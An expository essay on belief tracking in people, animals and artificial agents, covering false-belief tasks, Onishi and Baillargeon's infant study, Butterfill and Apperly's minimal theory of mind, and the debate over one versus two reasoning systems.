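# One reasoner or two: how people and artificial agents track what others believe

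## Why belief tracking looks both easy and hard

Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain what others do from what they see, want and believe. People use it all day without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on theory of mind describes a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Even if the phone is on the kitchen table and the onlooker knows it, the woman will keep searching her purse, because people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true.

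To predict what someone who has a false belief will do, people have to keep the real facts separate from what that person believes. In some settings they seem to do this instantly and with almost no effort, but in others they are slow and make mistakes, and a distracting task makes them worse. Researchers disagree about why. Some think humans have two separate systems for tracking beliefs, a fast one with narrow limits and a slow one with few limits. Others think a single reasoning process does all of it, and that the quality of its answers depends on how fully it describes the situation and how long it runs.

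"Belief tracking" is a term both camps can use for the ability, because it does not prejudge the answer. The handout *Mindreading & Joint Action* defines tracking someone's belief as having thoughts or actions that depend in some non-accidental way on whether that person holds it. This definition does not specify what goes on inside the tracker, so an animal or an infant could track beliefs, within limits, without having any idea of what a belief is.

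### Passing at four

The usual test of belief tracking is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child hears a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The child then has to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, and the child can reach it only by setting aside her own knowledge that the chocolate is in the drawer.

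*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of this kind. Its main age curve is based on 362 groups of children who had to judge someone else's false belief. At 30 months, children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about 44 months and did reliably better than chance from about 48 months. Guessing between two places would give 50% correct, so the youngest children were consistently choosing the wrong place, for example by saying that Maxi would look in the drawer.

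Children in these groups had followed the story, since they answered 98% of the control questions correctly, such as where the chocolate was now. It made little difference whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look or what he would think, or whether Maxi was a doll or a living person. Young children did just as badly with their own past beliefs. After finding sweets in a crayon box, they tended to deny that they had ever expected crayons.

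The age at which children pass, four, is more certain than what passing proves. Once children start to pass, many begin to fail a version that should be easy, in which the character watches the object move, leaves, and comes back. William Fabricius, a developmental psychologist, takes this as a sign that four-year-olds rely on a shortcut, assuming that someone who can't see an object doesn't know where it is and that someone who doesn't know will look in the wrong place. The shortcut gives the right answer for Maxi but the wrong one for a character who saw the move and has since been out of the room.

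Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, attributed the failures to the oddness of the question instead, since adults rarely ask where someone will look when everybody saw where the object went. They tested 165 children aged 4 to 7. In the key condition, one character had a true belief and another a false one, so the question had a point. Children did well on both characters, although the shortcut would have given the wrong answer for one of them.

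Fabricius objected that the result depended on the older children. Rakoczy and Schidelko replied in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (October 2026) that among children who had passed a false-belief screening test, every age group scored at least 75%. They also granted that this analysis was formally exploratory, and that children who understand belief may still use the shortcut at times. Four remains the better-supported age for when children begin to answer such questions by understanding belief, though they can evidently reach the same right answer through more than one kind of thinking.

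### The melon slice

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, reported that 15-month-olds show signs of understanding false beliefs, which would be surprising if that understanding takes four years to develop. Instead of asking a spoken question, the researchers measured how long infants looked at an event, on the principle that infants look longer at what they did not expect.

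Each infant sat facing a small stage with a green box, a yellow box and a toy slice of watermelon. An actor opened doors in the back wall, played with the slice, hid it in the green box, and later reached into that box twice as if to fetch it. One of four changes then left her with a true or a false belief about where the slice was. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and paused with her hand inside while the experimenters timed how long the infant looked.

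| What happened | Where the slice was | Where the actor should think it was | Reach that drew longer looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor watched the yellow box slide towards the green one and back; the slice stayed put | Green box | Green box | Yellow box |
| The actor watched the slice move to the yellow box | Yellow box | Yellow box | Green box |
| The slice moved to the yellow box while the actor could not see | Yellow box | Green box | Yellow box |
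| The actor watched the slice move to the yellow box; it then went back out of her sight | Green box | Yellow box | Green box |

The third row is the Maxi story without words. The infants knew that the slice was in the yellow box, yet they looked longer when the actor reached there, as though they had expected her to reach for the green one. In all four conditions, they looked longer when her reach did not fit her belief. The probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was below 0.0001 (F(1, 48) = 31.24), and the pattern also held in the two false-belief conditions alone. The groups were small, with seven infants in each of the eight combinations of belief and reach, 56 in all.

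Together, the four conditions rule out several simpler explanations. If infants had expected the actor to go where the slice really was, they would have shown the opposite pattern in the last two rows. If they had expected her to repeat her earlier reaches, they would have looked longer at the yellow box every time.

Onishi and Baillargeon themselves discussed a remaining explanation, that the infants may have learned a rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Using this rule requires infants to keep the actor's view apart from their own, which is impressive at 15 months, but not to think of her as believing anything. Onishi and Baillargeon preferred their own reading for two reasons. They assumed that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour through mental states, which comes close to assuming the point in dispute. They also cited newer results in which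 infants predicted where an actor would search even though she had to work out the hiding place from clues, and argued that one concept of belief explains such cases more simply than a growing list of rules. Defenders of the rule claimed that their explanation was the simpler one. Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, concluded that simplicity would not settle the matter.

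Later studies of infants have produced contradictory results, including failed replications, and most researchers still think theory of mind emerges in the preschool years. But the puzzle does not depend on infants alone. Apperly and Butterfill describe an experiment in which three-year-olds heard about Sam, whose cheese someone moved while he slept. When asked where Sam would look for it, they wrongly named its new location. When the experimenter only wondered aloud where Sam would look, the same children correctly looked at the place where he thought it was.

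### Adults have the same trouble

The tension persists into adulthood. Conversation seems to require constant belief tracking. A listener who hears "it's in the other drawer" has to work out which drawer the speaker has in mind before the next sentence arrives. Yet in direct tests of belief reasoning, adults are slower to answer an unexpected question about what a character believes than a matched question about how things are, and a second task that occupies their memory can disrupt their answers. In other experiments, adults respond to a bystander's view of the scene even when it is irrelevant to their task.

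Apperly and Butterfill argue that belief reasoning as flexible as adults' can be should be demanding, because any fact might turn out to matter. The actor behind the closed doors might have heard the slice slide across the stage. A colleague might have told her about the move, or she might know from last week that the experimenters always switch the boxes. Searching through all these possibilities would take more time than conversation allows. So either conversation relies on a less demanding way of tracking beliefs, or it relies on belief tracking less than theorists have supposed. Apperly and Butterfill take the first option. They say their case for it is indirect, because it starts from what conversation appears to require. Direct evidence of efficient tracking in adults was only beginning to appear when they wrote.

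### Representation, procedure and effort

"Easy" and "hard" cases could differ in what the reasoner represents, in the procedure it applies to that representation, or in how much effort it can make. Arguments about whether there is one system or two often conflate these differences, and the melon story helps to separate them.

The first issue is representation, the description of the scene from which the reasoner starts. The simplest useful description is that the slice is in the yellow box and the actor wants it. A richer one adds that the actor last encountered the slice in the green box. This relation between a person, an object and a place, which the two-systems literature calls registration, resembles a belief but is not one. In a full description, the actor believes *that the slice is in the green box*. The content of a belief is a whole proposition, so she could also believe that there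 is no slice in the yellow box, which a record of where she last encountered the slice cannot express. In the experiment, the record and the full belief both predict a reach into the green box, so looking times cannot show which description the infants used.

Full beliefs can also contain other beliefs. "The actor believes that the slice is in the green box" describes a first-order belief. If a second person watches the actor through a side window, the watcher may have a second-order belief, that the actor believes that the slice is in the green box. Nothing in the idea of belief limits the nesting to two levels, and Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, list this among the features that make beliefs demanding to represent. Researchers have studied second-order beliefs separately from first-order ones; *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* deals with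 children aged 5 to 10.

Separately, a reasoner could reach the same prediction by any of three procedures. Given that the actor last encountered the slice in the green box, the reasoner might apply a fixed rule and expect her to reach there. It might instead recall a similar episode, such as a flatmate looking for her keys on the hook after someone had taken them, and expect the actor to behave similarly. Or it might reason from causes, predicting that she will reach into the green box because she wants the slice and believes it is there.

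Effort is how long the procedure may run and how much memory and attention it may use. Suppose a reasoner starts with the least detailed description and predicts a reach into the yellow box, where the slice is. If it stops there, it has made the three-year-old's mistake. If it can continue, it may notice that the doors were shut during the move, add this to the description, run the same procedure again and predict a reach into the green box. The extra effort has produced a richer representation, but to an observer, a quick wrong answer or a slow right one looks just like a switch from a simple system to a more sophisticated one.

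Researchers can agree about what quick and slow reasoning represent and still disagree about the procedure behind them. Apperly and Butterfill hold that the quick system represents something short of belief and that a separate, later-developing system represents beliefs themselves. Rabkina and McFate (2022), in *Efficient and Effortful Theory of Mind Reasoning in the AToM Cognitive Model*, accept that quick reasoning can use descriptions without explicit beliefs and slow reasoning can use fuller ones, but they deny that this takes two systems. In their computer model, AToM, both kinds of reasoning use the same process of recalling and matching past cases, and a limit on the number of rounds sets the effort. An experiment showing that quick responses miss some feature of belief supports the view of representation that both accounts share. Deciding between the accounts requires evidence about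 the procedure itself, such as whether quick responses always miss the same features or whether what they miss changes with a person's experience and available effort.

Others attribute young children's failures almost entirely to the effort the task requires. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, describe and reject a view on which even infants represent real beliefs, but three-year-olds fail the spoken task because they must also choose between answers and hold back what they know. The pooled data of Wellman and colleagues count against that view. Several changes to the task made it easier, such as presenting the move as a deliberate trick on Maxi, but most of them helped children of all ages about equally, and children still progressed from wrong to right answers with age. If task demands alone were hiding the ability,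 reducing them should have raised the youngest children's performance above chance.

A programmer who builds an artificial agent to work alongside others has to make the same choices. A warehouse robot could keep a table of where each colleague last saw each item, which takes little computation and works until a colleague learns of a move by text message. The programmer can then add a second module for full beliefs, or give a single reasoner richer descriptions and more time when the simple prediction fails. Many formal models leave out the first step. As *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) points out, they generally take what others know and believe as an input, so someone has to decide how to infer and represent it before the model can run. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) equates real theory of mind with the ability to use both effortful deliberation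 and low-effort shortcuts, flexibly and well. An agent with either one or two modules could meet that standard.

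## Tracking beliefs without representing them

Butterfill and Apperly imagine a woman called Sinéad who has no concept of toxins but treats anything that smells foul as dangerous to eat. She does not offer foul-smelling food to her family or hide it from rivals. She will sometimes be wrong, but in a useful range of cases she can track which foods are toxic by representing how they smell. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether an observer could track beliefs in a similar way, by representing something simpler that usually accompanies them.

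Their candidate is registration, which is central to their "minimal theory of mind", a set of four principles for predicting what people will do. They imagine an observer, Lucky, who at first can represent only how other people's bodies move. They then give her one principle at a time and work out what each lets her predict. They do not suggest that children or species acquire the principles in this order.

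### Four principles

An agent's *field* is a set of objects, roughly those she could perceive at the time. It is defined only by physical conditions, such as distance, lighting, her posture, the direction of her eyes and whether an opaque barrier is in the way. An agent *encounters* an object when it is in her field. She *registers* an object at a location if that is where she most recently encountered it. Encountering ends when she turns away, but registration lasts until she encounters the object somewhere else. So a registration, like a belief, can be wrong. It is correct only if the object is where she registers it.

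With these terms in place, the principles are short:

1. Bodily movements form units, and each unit has a goal, an outcome that the movements occur in order to bring about.
2. An agent cannot act with a goal that involves a particular object unless she has encountered that object.
3. To succeed in such an action, she must register the object correctly.
4. When she acts, she will act as if the object were where she registers it.

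Several of these principles are not true in general. People look for things they have only heard about, and they sometimes find things by luck. Butterfill and Apperly accept this because Lucky only needs principles that together work in a limited but useful range of cases, as Sinéad's nose does.

A goal in this sense is an outcome, not a state of mind such as an intention. On the simplest version, a reach has the goal of getting the melon slice if reaches of that kind have got such things in the past and this one is happening partly because they did. If Lucky had to work out people's intentions to find their goals, she would need the full theory of mind that the construction is supposed to avoid.

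John Michael and Wayne Christensen objected that the account did not adequately explain how an observer could identify goals with little cognitive effort. In *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, Butterfill and Apperly (2016) replied by suggesting that the observer's own motor system might do this. When people watch an action, their brains represent its possible outcomes and predict how the movement will unfold, much as if they were planning it themselves. If a failed prediction weakened the representation of the outcome it was based on, the outcome that remained would often be the real goal.

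An observer may also need to anticipate what an agent will go for before the agent moves. Butterfill and Apperly sketched a simple "prefers" relation for this. Each time an agent reaches for a ball when she could have reached for a teddy, the observer raises the probability that she will choose the ball over the teddy. Both ideas are conjectures, but they show that it is at least possible to identify goals with little mental effort.

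### The principles as a procedure

Butterfill and Apperly give principles rather than a program, but it is easy to write a program that follows them. The observer keeps a table with a row for each agent and a column for each object. Each cell holds one location or is blank.

- **Update:** Whenever an object is in an agent's field, write the object's location in her cell for it, replacing any earlier entry. Otherwise, leave the cell alone.
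- **Blank cell:** Predict that she will not act on that object.
- **Filled cell:** If she wants the object, predict that she will go to the location in the cell. Predict success only if the object is really there.
- **Observed success:** If she acts successfully on an object, write the place where she found it in her cell.

The last rule applies the third principle in reverse. If success requires correct registration, success is evidence of it. Suppose a colleague tells the actor in the melon experiment that the slice has moved, and she reaches straight into the yellow box and takes it. An observer who missed the conversation never saw her encounter the slice there, but can now infer that she registered it there. This inference conflicts with defining registration by the last encounter. Butterfill and Apperly resolve such conflicts by having later principles override earlier ones.

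Michael questioned this flexibility in Brains' *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, an online discussion of the 2013 paper. He pointed out that in some infant studies, the agent's information does not come from her last encounter with the object. In one study, someone tells her that the object has moved. Butterfill replied that registration must have several possible sources if infants are to succeed on false-belief tasks with minimal theory of mind alone. But every additional source removes a failure that the theory would otherwise predict, which makes the theory harder to test.

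The false-belief version of the melon story takes only a few steps:

| Event | Is the slice in the actor's field? | Actor's cell for the slice | Where the slice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hides it in the green box | Yes | Green box | Green box |
| It moves while the doors are shut | No | Green box | Yellow box |
| The doors open, with the slice out of sight in a box | No | Green box | Yellow box |

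The procedure predicts that the actor will reach into the green box and fail to find the slice. An infant who relied on it would look longer if the actor reached into the yellow box, and the infants did look longer in that case. The procedure also fits the other three conditions. In one, the actor watches the slice move to the yellow box but does not see it return. Her cell changes to "yellow box" and stays that way, so the procedure predicts that she will reach there, as the infants seemed to expect.

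The table is small and easy to update. Four agents and five objects need at most 20 entries, and when one object moves, at most four of them change. Apperly and Butterfill identify two restrictions that limit the processing required. A registration must relate an agent to objects and properties, never to whole propositions, and each registration must affect action independently of the others or interact with them only in ways that fixed rules can capture. The observer therefore never has to search through everything she knows for something that might change the prediction.

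The table can record only a tiny fraction of the states of belief an agent could be in, even about where the five objects are. Suppose each object can be in any of three places. Each cell in an agent's row holds one of those places or nothing, so the row has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states. The objects can be arranged in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and an agent might consider any selection of those arrangements possible. That allows about 2²⁴³ states of belief, a number with 74 digits. Recording a row takes 10 bits, while recording one of these states of belief can take 243.

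### Chimpanzees competing for fruit

Butterfill and Apperly also apply their principles to an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee sat in cages on either side of a middle cage. Experimenters placed a piece of fruit in the middle cage, on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags, where the dominant could not see it from her door. The subordinate watched all of this and could see whether the dominant's door was open. The dominant usually had to wait until the subordinate started to enter the middle cage, so the subordinate could not simply react to what the dominant did.

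In the "uninformed" condition, the dominant's door was shut while the experimenters placed the fruit. Her cell for the fruit is blank, so the procedure predicts that she will not go for it and the subordinate can safely take it. In the matched control condition, the dominant watched the fruit being placed, so her cell holds the correct location and the subordinate would do better to stay away.

In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, then the experimenters shut her door and moved it to the other. She has encountered the fruit, so the second principle no longer rules out her going for it. But her cell holds the wrong bag, so the third principle predicts that she will fail, which is all the subordinate needs to know. The fourth principle adds that the dominant will go to the wrong bag.

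Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants. They got more of the fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matched controls (P < 0.01 for each comparison). However, a dominant who does not know where the fruit is will lose it more often whether or not the subordinate has worked out what she knows. How often subordinates held back from approaching is a better measure of what they were tracking. They held back more when the dominant had watched the fruit being placed than when she was uninformed (P < 0.01). In the misinformed comparison, six of seven animals showed the same tendency, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.109). So the experiment is stronger evidence that subordinates track whether a rival has seen the food than that they track where she wrongly registers it.

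In a second experiment, Hare and colleagues sometimes replaced the dominant who had watched with one who had not, and the subordinates adjusted their behaviour, as one would expect if they kept a separate row for each rival. In a third, subordinates had to choose between two hidden pieces of food. The dominant had seen the experimenters hide only one of them. Subordinates using the table should prefer the other piece, but the animals showed no consistent preference. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed form of the competition.

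Scrub-jays, which store food and steal from each other, also seem to remember who saw what. Butterfill and Apperly describe a study in which jays hid some food in front of one competitor and some in front of another. When the first competitor was present again, the jays preferred to dig up and re-hide the food it had seen them store. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that representing registrations would be enough to produce such behaviour, not that jays or chimpanzees actually do so.

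### What the table cannot hold

A signature limit is a characteristic failure that reveals which system or representation produced a response. Apperly and Butterfill take the idea from research on number. Infants aged 14 months tend to search a box twice after seeing two objects go in and three times after seeing three, but only once after seeing four. This seems to be a limit of the system that infants use for counting small sets, since nothing about the number four explains it. Similarly, an observer who relies on registrations should fail in cases where the nature of belief gives no reason to expect failure.

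The procedure cannot record a belief that an object is absent from a place, because a cell can hold only a place where the actor registers the object. Suppose she last saw the slice in the yellow box, and someone takes it away while she is out. When she comes back, opens the box and finds it empty, anyone watching would expect her to look somewhere else. But the slice is not in her field, so the update rule changes nothing, and the procedure predicts that she will go back to the yellow box. Erasing the entry would not help, since a blank cell means that she will not go after the slice at all. Beliefs that involve "some" or "every" cause similar trouble. If the actor thinks that the slice is in one of the boxes but does not know which, no single entry is right.

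Butterfill and Apperly allow that someone can register properties other than location, such as colour or size. An observer might then track which melons someone registers as large and which as yellow, but probably not which she registers as large yellow melons. Each combination would have to be added to the table separately, and ten properties can form 1,023 combinations. Someone who can think about full beliefs doesn't need these additions, because she can combine any ideas she has.

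Butterfill and Apperly take an example of mistaken identity from a film in which a woman called Charly is also known as Samantha. Mitch can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is, because he may not know that they are the same person. But registration is a relation, so R(Mitch, Charly, Baltimore) and Charly = Samantha together imply R(Mitch, Samantha, Baltimore), just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. There is one woman, so the table has one column for her. An observer who relied on the table could not understand why Mitch keeps searching for Samantha after finding out where Charly is.

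A cell records which object an agent registers and where, but not how it looked to her. This is enough for level-1 perspective-taking, knowing whether someone sees an object, but not for level-2 perspective-taking, knowing how the object looks to her, such as whether she sees it from the back or the side.

Experimenters have made particular use of mistaken identity because it cleanly separates registration from belief in logic, though the two are harder to separate in an observer who cannot speak. Butterfill and Apperly proposed a test with two identical balls behind a screen. The infant sees both, but the protagonist only sees one at a time and has reason to think there is just one. When a ball rolls out and leaves the scene, the protagonist should believe that nothing is left behind the screen. If the infant is surprised when the protagonist reaches there anyway, Butterfill and Apperly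 would count this as evidence that the infant understands the protagonist's mistake about identity.

Zawidzki's *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly* offered a simpler explanation for such a result. If an observer can track registrations of properties as abstract as a type of food, perhaps it can also track registrations of how many things are in a group. The infant might then represent the protagonist as registering one ball where there are two, without thinking about identity. This objection shows that the predicted limits depend on which properties an observer can track as registered. Unless the theory specifies these properties in advance, its defenders could explain a success by adding another property.

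Infants' failures also need careful interpretation, since a task may simply be too hard for them. In the Brains discussion, Butterfill recommended pairing each belief task with one that is as similar as possible but does not involve belief. Researchers should also check that the children understand the subject matter. Failure to track mistakes about identity shows little if the child does not understand identity. He cited evidence that 14-month-olds understand it well enough.

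### Practice and behaviour rules

Registration is one possible explanation of fast belief tracking. Apperly and Butterfill discuss several others, which could all be partly right, and each predicts different failures.

One explanation for fast belief tracking is that people start out reasoning about beliefs slowly and become fast through practice. Adults once had to learn addition step by step, but seeing "4 + 6" can make them think of 10 even when it interferes with what they are doing. An expert poker player may infer what opponents believe in much the same way. Practice might even let people stop representing beliefs, as when a fencer who once had to work out what an opponent expected comes to respond directly to the opponent's movements. If practice is the whole explanation, people should be fast only in familiar kinds of situation, and they should be able to do slowly whatever they can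 do fast. Practice cannot explain what infants and scrub-jays do unless they, too, began with slow reasoning about beliefs.

Another explanation is that observers learn which behaviours tend to follow others. An observer who has often seen people turn towards an object and then approach it will expect the approach. This explanation predicts different errors. The observer should do worse with sequences that make just as much sense but are less common, such as turning towards an object and then moving away. Each individual's predictions should depend on what it has seen. And a regular sequence that can't be explained by what anyone thinks or wants should be as easy to learn as one that can.

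Innate rules, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, would not depend on experience in this way. But they connect one behaviour with another without giving the observer any record of the other person's point of view, so they do not easily explain why someone else's view of a scene can interfere with an observer's judgements about her own. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in the Brains discussion that a rule-follower might show the same interference, because noticing where someone is looking makes that place more salient.

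Butterfill and Apperly cite another experiment with scrub-jays as a problem for behaviour rules. Jays that had stolen food re-hid their own food after another bird had watched them store it, but jays that had never stolen did little re-hiding. The thieves may have expected other birds to steal as they had, which suggests that they represented the goal of stealing. But thieves may also have had more opportunity to learn what tends to happen to food that another bird has seen.

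Researchers disagree about how different registration is from a behaviour rule. Spaulding, in *Commentary on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, argues that someone who explains animal and infant behaviour by rules could accept all the principles without contradiction, since the principles mention only agents, objects, places and actions. Butterfill replied that registration is something distinct that encounters cause and that helps to cause actions. He conceded that this is not enough to make it mental, because other things, such as having swallowed something, can also come between two behaviours. He also withdrew the 2013 paper's flat statement that registrations are not representations, since registrations can be correct or incorrect.

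For prediction, what an observer can do with a registration matters more than whether it counts as mental. A single stored location can explain why the dominant chimpanzee goes to the wrong bag, why she fails to get the fruit, and why the outcome changes if she sees the fruit move. Separate behaviour rules could give the same predictions, but each kind of case would need its own rule. If a supporter of behaviour rules replaced them with one stored location per agent and object, the two theories would differ mainly in terminology.

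### What is computed, and how

Minimal theory of mind is a computational theory in the vision scientist David Marr's sense. It specifies what an observer works out and from what information, but not the mechanism. Butterfill and Apperly say it could be implemented in many ways, and they doubt that any observer represents its principles explicitly. A brain need not contain anything like a table, as long as it makes the same predictions. So the theory could describe either a dedicated system for tracking registrations or a general-purpose reasoner working from a description that leaves beliefs out.

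Spaulding observes that the 2013 version "is not explicitly committed to two (and only two) systems". The 2009 paper argued for two kinds of system, though a footnote allowed for more than one fast system. The 2013 paper says only that minimal theory of mind "may" remain distinct from full reasoning about beliefs throughout life. Zawidzki thinks even this suggestion goes beyond a theory of what is computed, because whether two abilities share a mechanism is a question about implementation.

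Apperly was also cautious about turning the theory into a working program. Full belief reasoning is hard to program because any fact might matter. He hoped that minimal theory of mind would make a simple version manageable, but admitted that it does not yet specify all the necessary simplifications. The table shows some of these gaps. Someone still has to specify what counts as an object, when an object is in an agent's field and what each agent is trying to do.

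The procedure handles Maxi's chocolate as easily as the melon slice. His cell contains "cupboard", so the procedure predicts that he will look in the cupboard. A three-year-old who answered by using it would pass the standard task, but most three-year-olds fail. Apperly and Butterfill call this "a genuine puzzle". They suggest that registrations guide where young children look, while their spoken answers come from a separate system that develops later.

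## The case for a separate flexible reasoner, and its critics

If registrations guide where a three-year-old looks while something else produces her spoken answer, the two must be separate enough to disagree. Apperly and Butterfill argued in 2009 that they are, and that they remain separate in adults. Their argument starts from what belief reasoning costs, and it comes down to six steps:

1. Adults can use anything they know to work out what someone believes, and they can ascribe any belief that they could hold themselves.
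2. Reasoning this freely about beliefs takes a lot of attention and working memory, because beliefs belong to explanations that are causal, abductive, normative and propositional.
3. An efficient process must avoid explanations with these features, so it cannot represent beliefs as such.
4. Adults track beliefs efficiently in some settings, and so do infants and some animals.
5. Adults must therefore have an efficient way of tracking beliefs that represents something simpler, as well as a costly way that represents beliefs.
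6. Efficiency requires restrictions that flexibility rules out. One system cannot provide both, so adults have two.

### What makes full belief reasoning costly

Apperly and Butterfill illustrate the four features with a woman who reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, takes them for sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. The explanation for her action is causal because what she saw led to a belief, the belief and a desire led to an intention, and the intention led her to reach. It is abductive because an observer finds it by looking for the best explanation, with no limit in principle on what might be relevant. It is normative because it shows why the reach was reasonable given what she believed. It is propositional because she believes a full proposition, that the grains are sugar.

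Apperly and Butterfill take it as more or less evident that such reasoning is demanding. This is plausible for abduction, given how many facts might matter. But people can sometimes ascribe a belief without any search. If Maxi's sister says, "He thinks it's still in the cupboard," her listener can ascribe that belief to Maxi at once. People quickly understand spoken sentences, which express propositions, so propositional content alone does not make a process slow.

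In their 2016 restatement of the two-systems account, Low and colleagues cite evidence that merely keeping someone else's false belief in mind takes adults extra effort. This supports step 2 without relying on abduction. However, the extra effort may come from the conflict between the belief and the facts, and an incorrect registration conflicts with the facts too. The argument from effort is therefore stronger for working out what someone believes than for keeping that belief in mind afterwards.

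### Why an innate module does not solve the problem

The psychologist Alan Leslie proposed a system that represents real beliefs from infancy. An innate "theory of mind module" produces candidate beliefs from observed behaviour, and a later-developing "selection processor" selects one by inhibiting the others. For Maxi, the candidates would be that the chocolate is in the drawer, where it really is, and that it is in the cupboard. Three-year-olds fail because their selection processor is too immature to inhibit the true candidate. Adults still need the selection processor, which would explain why belief reasoning is hard for them too.

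Apperly and Butterfill reply that innateness might explain how children get a concept of belief without learning it, but not how anyone uses it quickly. Adults reason about beliefs better than infants because they have more knowledge, memory and control. But using these resources also makes their reasoning slow, and in Leslie's theory they all feed into the same system. The module alone can't be the efficient tracker either, because it produces several candidate beliefs, and an observer who knows only that Maxi has one of two beliefs cannot predict where he will go.

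They also mention an objection by the psychologist Martin Doherty. To choose the right candidate, the selection processor needs information about which belief Maxi is likely to have. But working that out is belief reasoning, so the module doesn't seem to do the main part of the task. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) renewed this criticism. Leslie and his co-authors had suggested that the selection processor uses a learned database of relevant circumstances, but they did not explain how children build the database or how it supports a decision.

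These objections are convincing even if you doubt step 2, because they concern what the module leaves unexplained. But Apperly and Butterfill's further claim, that the module would be slow simply because it represents beliefs, depends on step 2. A defender of Leslie could reply that a module might produce propositions with little processing if it accepted only a narrow range of inputs.

### The model of number

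Apperly and Butterfill modelled their own solution on research into number. Infants can keep exact track of up to three or four objects. They can also compare larger collections approximately, but at six months the sizes must differ by a large ratio, such as 8 dots to 16. Several other species have similar abilities with similar limits.

Adults keep these abilities after they learn to count. When experimenters hurry them or stop them from counting, adults can still judge small sets exactly and compare large ones approximately. They can distinguish closer ratios than infants can, but the largest set they can judge exactly is about the same size. Counting works for sets of any size, but children take years to learn it, and it requires language, memory and attention. An adult may need to count 47 chairs but can still see at a glance that there are three cups. Apperly and Butterfill propose that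 people similarly gain the ability to reason about beliefs without losing the simpler ability they had as infants.

The analogy is weaker in several places. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, a critic of the two-systems account, points out that the approximate number system informs both what children do and what they say. A child can choose the bowl with more treats and also say which one it is. But three-year-olds who look at the right place for Maxi give the wrong spoken answer. If the belief systems are separate, they share less than the number systems do.

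Apperly and Butterfill cite evidence that five- and six-year-olds can make approximate comparisons between written numerals, apparently by linking each numeral to a rough quantity. Every numeral has such a quantity, but many beliefs, such as the belief that there is no melon in the box, have no corresponding registration. The flexible system therefore could not pass these beliefs to the efficient one.

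Apperly and Butterfill accept that the limit of three or four items in number tasks may come from a general system for attending to objects or remembering what one has seen. If so, a characteristic failure at a number task need not come from a system specifically for number, and the same could be true of failures at belief tasks. There is also stronger evidence that the number systems are separate in adults, since brain injury can damage either one and spare the other. Apperly and Butterfill had no comparable evidence for two belief systems.

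### What "separate" means

In this account, the two systems differ in the inputs they take as well as in what they represent. The efficient system responds to a restricted range of cues, such as where someone is looking, while the flexible system can use anything the observer knows. Little information passes between them. Both operate in adults, so neither replaces the other as people grow up.

Apperly and Butterfill considered several possibilities for how much information passes between the two systems. At one extreme, the efficient system might direct attention without ever informing a judgement, and at the other, the flexible system might depend on the efficient one. They leaned towards little direct exchange, partly because of an experiment in which children watched a character called Ed acquire a false belief and then bet on which of two slides he would come down. The children looked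 at the correct slide, but the younger ones confidently bet everything on the wrong one. If whatever guided their eyes had also informed their bets, they would probably have hesitated.

The claims about development could be true even if the claim about adults is false. Cognition and Culture's *Another look at the two-systems model of mindreading* ("mindreading" is another name for theory of mind) separates the proposal that an early system explains infants' successes from the proposal that children need a later one to answer questions about false beliefs. Both could be right even if the later system absorbed the early one during childhood. Rakoczy (2017) defended a refined version of the traditional view of when children acquire a theory of mind, and concluded that some form of two-systems account was the most plausible way to develop that view.

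By 2016, the separation had become less strict. Low and colleagues described the efficient system as "largely" automatic and allowed that parts of it may use some working memory. They expected the systems to remain "relatively distinct" but thought the two might exchange some information as children develop. These concessions make the account fit the evidence better, but they also make it harder to distinguish from one in which a single system works with varying effort.

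### From two representations to two systems

Even if steps 1 to 5 are right, they show only that adults use a simple description of other people in some cases and a full one in others. A single process could use both. For example, a navigation program can run the same search on a map of main roads or on one that also includes every footpath. The search is faster on the road map but always misses the shortcut across the park, which it would find on the full map. Both the speed and the consistent error come from the map the program uses.

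Step 6 is meant to close this gap. If a process may use any fact, deciding which facts to ignore takes effort, so an efficient process needs something that keeps most facts out. Apperly and Butterfill build this restriction into the efficient system. A single-process theorist can instead place it in whatever supplies the description, but then has to explain how most facts are left out at that stage. If a dedicated mechanism builds simple descriptions from lines of sight and the positions of objects, it will closely resemble the efficient system without the final step of predicting what the person will do.

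The children who watched Ed are harder for a single-process account to explain. On the simplest version of that account, extra time lets the reasoner add what was missing from its first description, so slow answers should be better than fast ones. But these children's considered bets were wrong even though their quick looks were right. A defender could say that asking for a bet changes the description, perhaps by drawing attention to where the object really is. This is possible but needs independent support.

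Signature limits provide another argument for separation. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, define a signature limit as a pattern of wrong or less than ideal responses that one process produces and "no other process under consideration would generate". For example, young children and adults both look at the wrong place when someone is mistaken about an object's identity, although most of the adults can say where that person will go. Low and colleagues infer from such findings that the fast process "does not completely overlap with the slow process". They were replying to the psychologist Wim De Neys, who had argued that, for reasoning in general, there is no solid evidence that some responses come only from fast processes and others only from slow ones. They argued that research on belief tracking provides such evidence.

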